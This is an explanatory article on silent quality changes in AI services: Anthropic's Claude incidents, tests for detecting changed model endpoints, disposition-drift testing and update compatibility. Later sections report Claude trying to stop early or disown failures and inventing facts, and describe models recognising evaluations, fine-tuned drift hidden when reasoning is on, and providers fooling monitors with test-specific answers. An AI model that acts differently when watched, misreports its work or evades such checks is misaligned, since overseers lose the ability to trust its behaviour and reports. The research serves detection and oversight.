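In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the top token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers believed they had found the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed the compiler error that the workaround had been hiding. Whether the error appeared depended on seemingly unrelated factors, such as how many requests a chip was handling together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too. It now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

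*Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, records that the company opened a public incident only in early September, about a month after the routing fault began. Anthropic's standard tests had missed the losses, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early losses were also small enough to be hard to detect. Even if every misrouted answer in early August had been wrong, accuracy across all Sonnet 4 requests would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On a 500-question test that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by almost two points.

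Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints they could read contradicted one another, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly serving a cheaper model at busy times. Anthropic replied, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It also promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the servers that customers use.

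### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code lets Claude read, edit and run a programmer's files, often for many steps without supervision. Complaints about it began in early March 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

| In effect | What Anthropic changed | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
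| 26 March to 10 April | Introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Told Claude to keep its messages short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how long Claude thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default and announced the change in an in-app message. Users could switch back, but most left the setting alone. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off.

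The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the code also cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working, increasingly without a record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's usage allowances faster than they expected.

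The length limit was a line in the system prompt that allowed Claude 25 words between actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once.

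Nobody could have noticed a drop of that size just by using the tool. It takes about 3,000 test tasks per version to show, by the usual statistical standards, that a fall from 80% to 77% isn't due to chance. The length limit also can't explain much of the outcry, because the limit lasted four days and began after the best-known complaints had appeared. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the bug, which was probably far worse for the users it affected.

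Together the changes looked like random variation. A programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have avoided both March changes. A colleague who took a long lunch in the middle of a task would have returned to find Claude losing earlier context. If the two had compared results, they would probably have attributed the difference to their prompts.

Anthropic's staff were poorly placed to notice the bug because many of them used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure of the internal checks to this. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tried the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated tests, which seldom sit idle for an hour. Anthropic took more than a week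 to find the cause once it started looking.

The improvements Anthropic promised in 2025 may well have worked. It could confirm immediately that its servers and API were sound, and people who used Claude through the API, without Claude Code, were unaffected. This time the problem was in software that server checks would not cover. Anthropic has now promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of tests on every change to its system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually.

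### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic repeated this assurance in April 2026, and nothing in either report contradicts it. But it covers only the model, which is less than a worried customer might think. Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse, so programmers got worse code from the same model. Anthropic says it was trying to reduce delays. Many users suspected the reason was a shortage of computing power. The company denied this, and no public evidence settles the matter.

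Users were angrier about the weeks of uncertainty. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who felt "gaslit". According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later implied that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Dave Kennedy, who runs a security company, welcomed Anthropic's report but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and cited its full technical account.

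Anthropic has a fair defence on the effort setting, which it announced, and it could not have announced a bug it had not found. Its answers in April are harder to defend. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) appeared on 16 April, six days after Anthropic fixed the bug. When Axios asked about the complaints, the company referred it to a 6 March post explaining how to change the effort setting. Someone who followed that advice in late March would still have had the bug, and would reasonably have concluded that the remaining trouble was their own fault.

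### What users' logs contributed

In early April 2026, a long complaint about Claude appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. The analysis behind the complaint, published by benvanik (2026) in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used a programmer's records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Claude wrote the text and ended it by asking for its ability to think to be restored.

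A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing anything. Up to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit. Between 8 and 23 March it read 2.0, and the share of its edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Claude Code recorded these actions as they happened, so the counts don't depend on anyone's memory or mood and are much better evidence than most of what people were posting at the time.

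The figures are still hard to interpret. The percentages imply that the good period contained only about 1,200 edits, against some 15,000 in March, because most of the January logs were gone. Reads per edit also fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, when quality was supposedly still good, so the ratio must depend heavily on the kind of work. The programmer's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects.

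In the analysis, a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. This difference may mean very little, because the programmer wrote the script in response to such incidents, adding each phrase after Claude had used it. Earlier incidents may therefore have gone uncounted.

The dates don't fully match Anthropic's account either. Reads per edit had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change Anthropic lists. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, offered a possible reason in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. On 9 February, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model set how long it thinks. Part of the decline may therefore come from a new model rather than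 from changes to the product around it.

The analysis attributed the quality losses mainly to another change, made in March, that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, and that someone reading saved sessions could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The analysis had partly allowed for that by estimating the length of hidden reasoning from a code attached to each block. The code had closely tracked the length of the reasoning when both were visible.

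Five complete conversations submitted by a user were more useful for finding a cause. In them, Claude had made up a version number and a list of software packages, among other things. Cherny, posting as bcherny, read the conversations. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, so the new default wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, and another said it didn't help. Anthropic's April report doesn't mention the problem.

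Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Claude Code deletes old sessions after 20 days by default, according to the GitHub analysis, so most users could compare Claude's recent work only with their memories of how good it had been in January.

### How far to trust complaints

In both episodes, as after OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, the people who complained were right that something was wrong. Willison (2026) noted that two months of complaints about Claude Code had turned out to have real causes. These cases alone are not enough reason to believe every complaint.

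But people also complain when little or nothing has changed. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar reports about Codex, its rival to Claude Code. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025) found no single large fault, only some smaller ones and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards rise even when the models stay the same. It keeps the pair of models being compared fixed, so any change in the verdicts must come from the judges, their prompts or the website. In ordinary use, rising standards and a declining product lead to the same complaints.

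One programmer in the Hacker News discussion searched the past month's sessions and found twice as many swear words per message in the latest week. The programmer wrote, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," and the count is consistent with either explanation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool develops a serious fault in one month out of ten, and that complaints surge in 80% of the months with a fault and 30% of the months without one. A surge then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 23%, which is enough to justify half an hour of checking but not cancelling a subscription.

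Specific complaints deserve more weight than vague ones. "Claude feels dumber" fits almost any explanation, but a working model hardly ever puts Thai characters into an English answer. If reports like that appear in 20% of months with a fault and 1% of months without one, seeing them in a given month raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 69%.

Even an accurate complaint may not apply to the person reading it. In September 2025, someone using Claude through Google's cloud had almost no chance of encountering the routing fault, so starting to double-check every answer would have wasted time. Several programmers in the Hacker News discussion said they had seen no decline, and some thought this was because they broke their work into small steps and reviewed each one. They may have been right, or they may never have left a session idle long enough to be affected.

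### What a pinned version guarantees

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended that programmers pin a version "to ensure consistent behavior", and gave the May 2025 version of Sonnet 4 as its example. Requests to Sonnet 4 were going to the wrong servers at the time, and pinning the version would not have protected programmers from this.

Anthropic currently promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. From the 4.6 generation onwards, this includes undated names, which people often assume lead to the latest version. The promise is valuable because it rules out the sort of change that Chen and colleagues measured in GPT-4.

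Pinning a model version does not prevent changes to the server that handles a request, the compiler, or the software that picks each token. It also does not cover the instructions, settings and conversation history that an app adds. Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from early March to late April 2026 had the same model throughout but was exposed to all three changes. API users were not exposed, whether or not they had pinned a version, because their requests did not go through Claude Code.

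Users can keep some of the other parts from changing. Those who had chosen an effort level instead of accepting the default would have avoided the March change. Users can also stay on an old version of Claude Code, but that delays repairs as well as new faults. A programmer who had frozen the app on 1 April would have kept the bug. Anthropic changes the software often. Its list of changes (2026) has entries for 6, 9 and 10 November, one of which records a change to the default Fable model.

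Pinning also makes a decline easier to investigate. If answers get worse while the version stays the same, a new model is probably not the cause, so the programmer can start by checking the settings, the app and the servers.

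## Detecting a changed model from the outside

A programmer who pins a model version has only the provider's word that nothing behind it has changed. Since 2024, researchers have developed tests that don't need the provider's help, which involve sending prompts and comparing the answers with earlier ones. The comparison is difficult because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

Statisticians treat the problem as a *hypothesis test*. The tester starts by assuming that the model is unchanged, so the old and new answers differ only by chance. They then measure how much the answers differ and report a change if chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

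A *false alarm* is a reported change that never happened, and a *missed change* is a real one that the test fails to report. Lowering the threshold reduces missed changes but increases false alarms. Reducing both errors takes more answers, which raises the cost of each check. False alarms are a particular nuisance for anyone who checks often. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 440 a year.

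A tester can shuffle the answers to find out how large a difference chance can produce. She pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference between the groups. She repeats this a thousand times. If the difference between the old and new answers is larger than 95% of the differences between the random groups, she reports a change.

### Comparing samples of text

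Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared ordinary output text. They used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and collected about ten continuations of each from both systems. They then compared continuations of the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both had the same token. Their measure of difference, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), combines three averages:

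MMD = (similarity of two old answers) + (similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (similarity of an old and a new answer)

Suppose two old answers match at 24% of positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new answer should also match at 24%, and the MMD is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.48 = 0. If an old and a new answer match at only 18%, the MMD is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.36 = 0.12.

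Gao and colleagues compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected 77.4% of these changes, though it did much worse on the mildest compression. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code, which has little to do with continuing Wikipedia articles.

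"Model Equality Testing" reports tests, run in the summer of 2024, of 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven endpoints failed the comparison. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, is a co-founder of Together AI.

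### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services will return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities that a model calculates for its next token. These *log probabilities* carry much more information than the chosen token alone, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
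2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Do this ten times, and average each token's log probability.
4. Take the gap between the old and new average for each token, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps.

The result is S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. Averaging is necessary because servers process many people's requests together, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic.

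A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and compression usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts the next-token probabilities even after "x". The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. In one small model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step did.

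The researchers sent an hourly request to each of 189 live endpoints for more than four months. Monitoring an endpoint this way costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, and 34 of them affected models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier ones. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The count is probably too low, because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

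The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them.

### Prompts on which two answers tie

Some of the same researchers published a test that needs only the output text (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). They look for *border inputs*, which are prompts on which two tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's first choice.

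*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero it should always pick the likeliest one, so most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the weights. On a border input, two tokens are tied for likeliest, and tiny variations in the arithmetic decide between them, so both turn up over repeated runs. A slight change to the weights is enough to break the tie, after which only one of them appears. The paper proves that, for an idealized model, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise falls to zero if one token leads, but grows without limit for almost any change if two or more are tied.

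To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. She then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to see how often each answer appears. To check the model later, she sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the answers with the earlier ones.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. It will do so on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

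In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but they do because computers round numbers. The researchers found at least one border input on about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier search for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

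The table reports accuracy as *AUC*, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The changes were mostly small, and much harder to detect than a swap between unrelated models.

| Test | What the tester needs | AUC | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | Output text | 0.67 | About 17 cents |
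| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | About 0.02 cents |
| Border inputs | Output text, and control of temperature | 0.90 | About 0.03 cents |

The costs are based on the two papers' figures for GPT-4.1 and exclude the first batch of answers. The border-input test used a somewhat different set of models and changes, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.92 means little. The gap between either figure and 0.67 is real, although the researchers who measured it were comparing a rival's method with their own. Comparing text is still useful for testers who want to use their own prompts and long answers. The other two tests use only the first token of each answer.

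### Changes that matter

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that no user would care about. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence over successive checks, which limits false alarms. It detected most deliberate changes at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it reported a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to different hardware. The alarm correctly reported a change, but it did not show that the answers had got worse.

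OpenAI used to include a code called `system_fingerprint` with each response to identify the configuration behind it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using one unchanging prompt. The six model names they tested, including four pinned versions, each returned between 37 and 223 different codes. The code changed too often for a programmer to recheck everything each time.

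In the spring of 2026, they counted 129 codes for the pinned August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked its log probabilities from June to December 2025 and found no change large enough to report. The periods differ, and OpenAI has never explained exactly what the code means, but most of the variation probably makes little difference to the answers. OpenAI has since marked the code as obsolete.

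The size of a detected difference is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, differences in the text explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two systems can both fail a problem while writing different code. An alarm from one of these tests is therefore a reason to check the system on the work it is used for. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their test as a cheap first stage before a fuller investigation.

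### Kaplan's test for changed dispositions

The fuller investigation also needs to distinguish real change from chance. Kaplan built a test for changes in a model's *disposition*, its stable tendencies, such as accepting shutdown or refusing dangerous requests. The test has 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. For example, a self-interest question might offer the model more access than its task needs. Another language model classifies the replies as aligned or not.

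Kaplan first compared each model with itself by asking it every question twice, as Chen and colleagues had done with their opinion survey. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, with no consistent direction. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

From this kind of variation, Kaplan calculated the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time. It is 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. For a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer on self-interest, this came to about 3 points. For models whose answers varied more, it was 6.5 to 11 points, and for the short set of harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better grader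 would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the models being tested.

Kaplan then created drift in known amounts by fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between 1% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the data are harmless. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered the rate at which one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

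The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with reasoning switched on and off:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned self-interest answers, Qwen reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| The same, Qwen not reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| The same, Llama (cannot reason) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
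| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| The same, Qwen not reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unaffected, and the test put any shift in its self-interest answers within 3 points either way. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often. Measurements of its internal activity also showed that the model had moved most of the way towards the fully harmful version.

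Very little reasoning was needed to hide the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% level, reasoning limited to 256 tokens reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, although the limit usually cut the model off partway through. The model doesn't seem to have been covering up bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. The fine-tuning, which used examples without any reasoning, may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. Kaplan's experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

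A safety test run at one reasoning setting is weak evidence about a model's behavior at another, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. This matters because providers change how long their models reason, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in early 2026, though nothing suggests that either change exposed hidden drift.

An overall score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful version of Qwen scored only 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. (With new questions, the fall was 12.)

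Kaplan tested only two small models and caused the drift deliberately, using far more harmful data than a provider is likely to use by accident. Kaplan did not test any closed model or any provider's update, so nobody yet knows how often real updates cause this kind of drift or whether reasoning hides it as well in larger models.

### Trust scores across model generations

Some changes don't need to be detected because the developer announces a new generation under a new number, but buyers may still rely on the previous generation's safety and fairness scores. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such scores carry over in four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It tested three successive generations of each family on the same five sets of 200 questions, which covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and when to refuse a request.

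From one generation to the next, scores changed by 8.0 points on average, where chance alone would have produced about 2.2. Of these changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Gemma's truthfulness score fell from 44.8% to 35.2% to 29.7%, while its score on one of the bias tests went from 31.7% to 30.3% to 65.0%. Some of the new generations were larger models, but the average change was still 7.7 points where the size stayed the same.

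These measurements are rough. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and two of those four used simple rules to determine the correct answers. The researchers also limited replies to 64 tokens and took the first or last option letter as the model's answer. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. A drop that steep may partly reflect a change in how the model formats its answers, as happened with GPT-4's code in June 2023.

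Even so, the results are a good reason not to apply an old score to a new model. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting every score with the exact model version and test date, and retesting at each materially new release. They don't claim the result applies to closed or larger models.

### When the tester gets different treatment

All of these tests assume that the model behaves the same way for a tester as for everyone else, but some models can tell when someone is testing them. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a Claude model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Kaplan's own questions were also easy to recognize, and two other models rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the most test-like self-interest questions than on the others. This is reassuring about accidental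 drift, but a model deliberately hiding a change could still have passed.

Providers can also treat testers differently from other users, sometimes unintentionally. Anthropic's August 2025 routing fault tended to affect the same people repeatedly, so a monitor running from one account might well have detected nothing. A monitor using the API would also have missed all three 2026 changes to Claude Code.

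A dishonest provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, which researchers call *model substitution*. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test could no longer detect a compressed model when only a fifth of the answers came from it. Standard exams were little better at detecting substitution. On one widely used exam, the full version of Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a compressed version 77.8%. A customer who cares only about exam questions loses almost nothing from that swap, but she still isn't getting the model she paid for, and the compressed one may do worse on other work.

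A provider could also learn to recognize the test. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot, and the provider could answer it with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their argument is more convincing for large companies than for an obscure reseller. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler version, in which the provider tunes a new configuration to give the old answers to the prompts that testers normally use.

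A few alternatives make it harder for a dishonest provider to avoid detection. *DiFR* (2025) compares a service's output with that of a trusted copy that uses the same random numbers, so there are far fewer answers an honest provider could have given. It requires such a copy, so it is little use for closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for signs of substitution in the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

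### Hardware attestation

The most thorough remedy is to have the hardware certify what it is running. The provider loads the model and its software into a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of the processor that even the provider cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware produces a signed report containing a short code calculated from the weights and software. The code changes if any part of them changes. The service signs its answers with a key tied to that report, and a customer can check that the code matches the one she saw when she tested the model.

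This slows the model only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests running at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, about 3% fewer, and the first token took 79 milliseconds to arrive instead of 68. The slowdown may be different for large models that run on many chips.

The larger obstacle is that providers have to take part. They need suitable hardware, and they must publish enough about their software for outsiders to know what a given code stands for. Customers must also trust the chipmaker. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system.

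Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they have been very slow to generate. One system needed several minutes per proof for a medium-sized language model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a more efficient audit based on such proofs. It would also check for overbilling, where a provider charges for more tokens than it used, which comparing answers cannot reveal.

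Attestation would show a customer whether the configuration is exactly the one she tested, but not whether a new one is worse. If configurations change about as often as OpenAI's codes did, she will seldom have the same one for long. She would still have to decide which changes justify testing the model again on her own work.

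## Users after an update that makes the AI more accurate

An update can make an AI system more accurate and still lead its users to make worse decisions. Few people follow an AI system every time. They learn where it is usually right and follow it there, and an update can introduce errors in those cases.

### The box-sorting game

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an online game. Paid workers inspected boxes with help from an AI called Marvin, which labelled each box defective or not. A worker could accept the label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

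The game set the right answers at random, so workers could not learn to inspect the boxes themselves. They could only learn which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, because its errors followed a rule, such as "wrong on every blue square", and the score changed after each box. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so accepting all its answers earned nothing on average (80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents per 100 boxes). A worker who had learned the rule and pressed "compute" only for blue squares would earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents.

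The game ran for 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% at round 75. For one group of workers, Marvin's errors were still confined to the same kind of box. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the kind of box Marvin got wrong (from blue squares to small blue squares, for example) and introduced no new mistakes. For the third group, Marvin began to make mistakes on boxes it had previously got right.

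Compatible updates raised people's scores. After the incompatible update, people scored lower than workers who got no update, even though the AI was now more accurate. Their scores settled again once they had learned the new rule.

The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose a worker had learned to distrust blue squares, but all of Marvin's errors now fall on other boxes. Until she notices, she accepts Marvin's answer for 80 boxes in every 100, and it is right for 65 of them and wrong for 15. She earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, down from 320. A worker who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would now earn 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents.

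Once the user has learned the new rule, she earns 340 cents per 100 boxes, only 20 more than before the update. With 75 rounds left, she would have to learn it within about five rounds to earn more in total than she would have without the update. The game was therefore weighted against incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues chose the harsh penalty for wrong acceptances to imitate high-stakes work, but a milder one would not have reversed the result. If a wrong acceptance cost 4 cents instead of 16, her earnings per 100 boxes would still drop from 320 cents to 200 until she noticed the change.

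The new rule was also harder to learn because it involved three features of a box instead of two, which may explain some of the slow recovery. But the game was easier than most real work in one way, because workers found out about each mistake immediately.

### The same problem for a doctor

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be back in hospital soon after discharge, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

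Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them elderly. The old version is wrong about 50, all of them younger. The new version is wrong about 20, all of them elderly. With the payoffs from the game, her gains depend on when she follows the system:

| She follows the system on | Old version (95%) | New version (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients only | $4 | $0 |
| Younger patients only | $26 | $36 |
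| Everyone | $30 | $36 |

A doctor who follows the system only on elderly patients used to accept 100 right answers, worth $4. Now she accepts 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, gaining $3.20 on the right answers and losing $3.20 on the wrong ones, which leaves her with nothing. The update hurts her because she had paid attention to where the system did well, though it would have benefited a doctor who followed the system on every patient.

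She was also too cautious before the update. With these payoffs, following the system is worthwhile wherever it is right more than 80% of the time, and the old version was right for 94% of younger patients. If she notices the change and starts following the system for them, she will earn $36. But she may take a while to notice. If the system wrongly predicts that a patient will stay well, she may find out when the patient returns. If it wrongly predicts a readmission, she enrols a patient who would have stayed well anyway, and the programme appears to have worked.

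### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues proposed a *compatibility score* for updates:

compatibility score = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

In the doctor's case, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new version is also right about 930 of them, so the score is 930/950, or 0.98. This is the lowest score possible for two versions with these accuracies, because all the new version's errors are on patients the old version got right. Any two very accurate versions will therefore have a high score, even if they make completely different errors.

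The score also doesn't show whom the new errors affect. If all 20 new errors had been on younger patients the old version got right, the score would still be 0.98, and the doctor would have kept her $4. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update *globally compatible* if it introduces no new errors, which makes it safe for every user, and *locally compatible* with a particular user if it introduces none in the cases where she trusts the system.

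To see how real models score, they trained simple models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The tasks were predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. The new version was better overall every time:

| Task | Compatibility, logistic regression | Compatibility, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.72 | 0.53 |
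| Credit risk | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the better model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had predicted correctly. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, and the old models were weak, so these scores are probably lower than those of most updates users encounter.

Recent language models do better, but updates still make some correct answers wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the judgments that 3.1 had got right, a compatibility score of 0.943. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, the loss was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The score depends partly on how each user writes the prompt, so a provider can't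 give one figure that holds for everybody.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open models. In one test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 programming problems, depending on the update, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. New versions could also get easy questions wrong that old ones had answered correctly. For example, an older Qwen model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, which is correct, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

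Researchers tried to predict which answers an update would make wrong. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the best warning sign was low confidence in the new version's answer. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No single sign worked best for every update. Most users couldn't apply these methods, which require access to the model's internals.

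### Making updates more compatible

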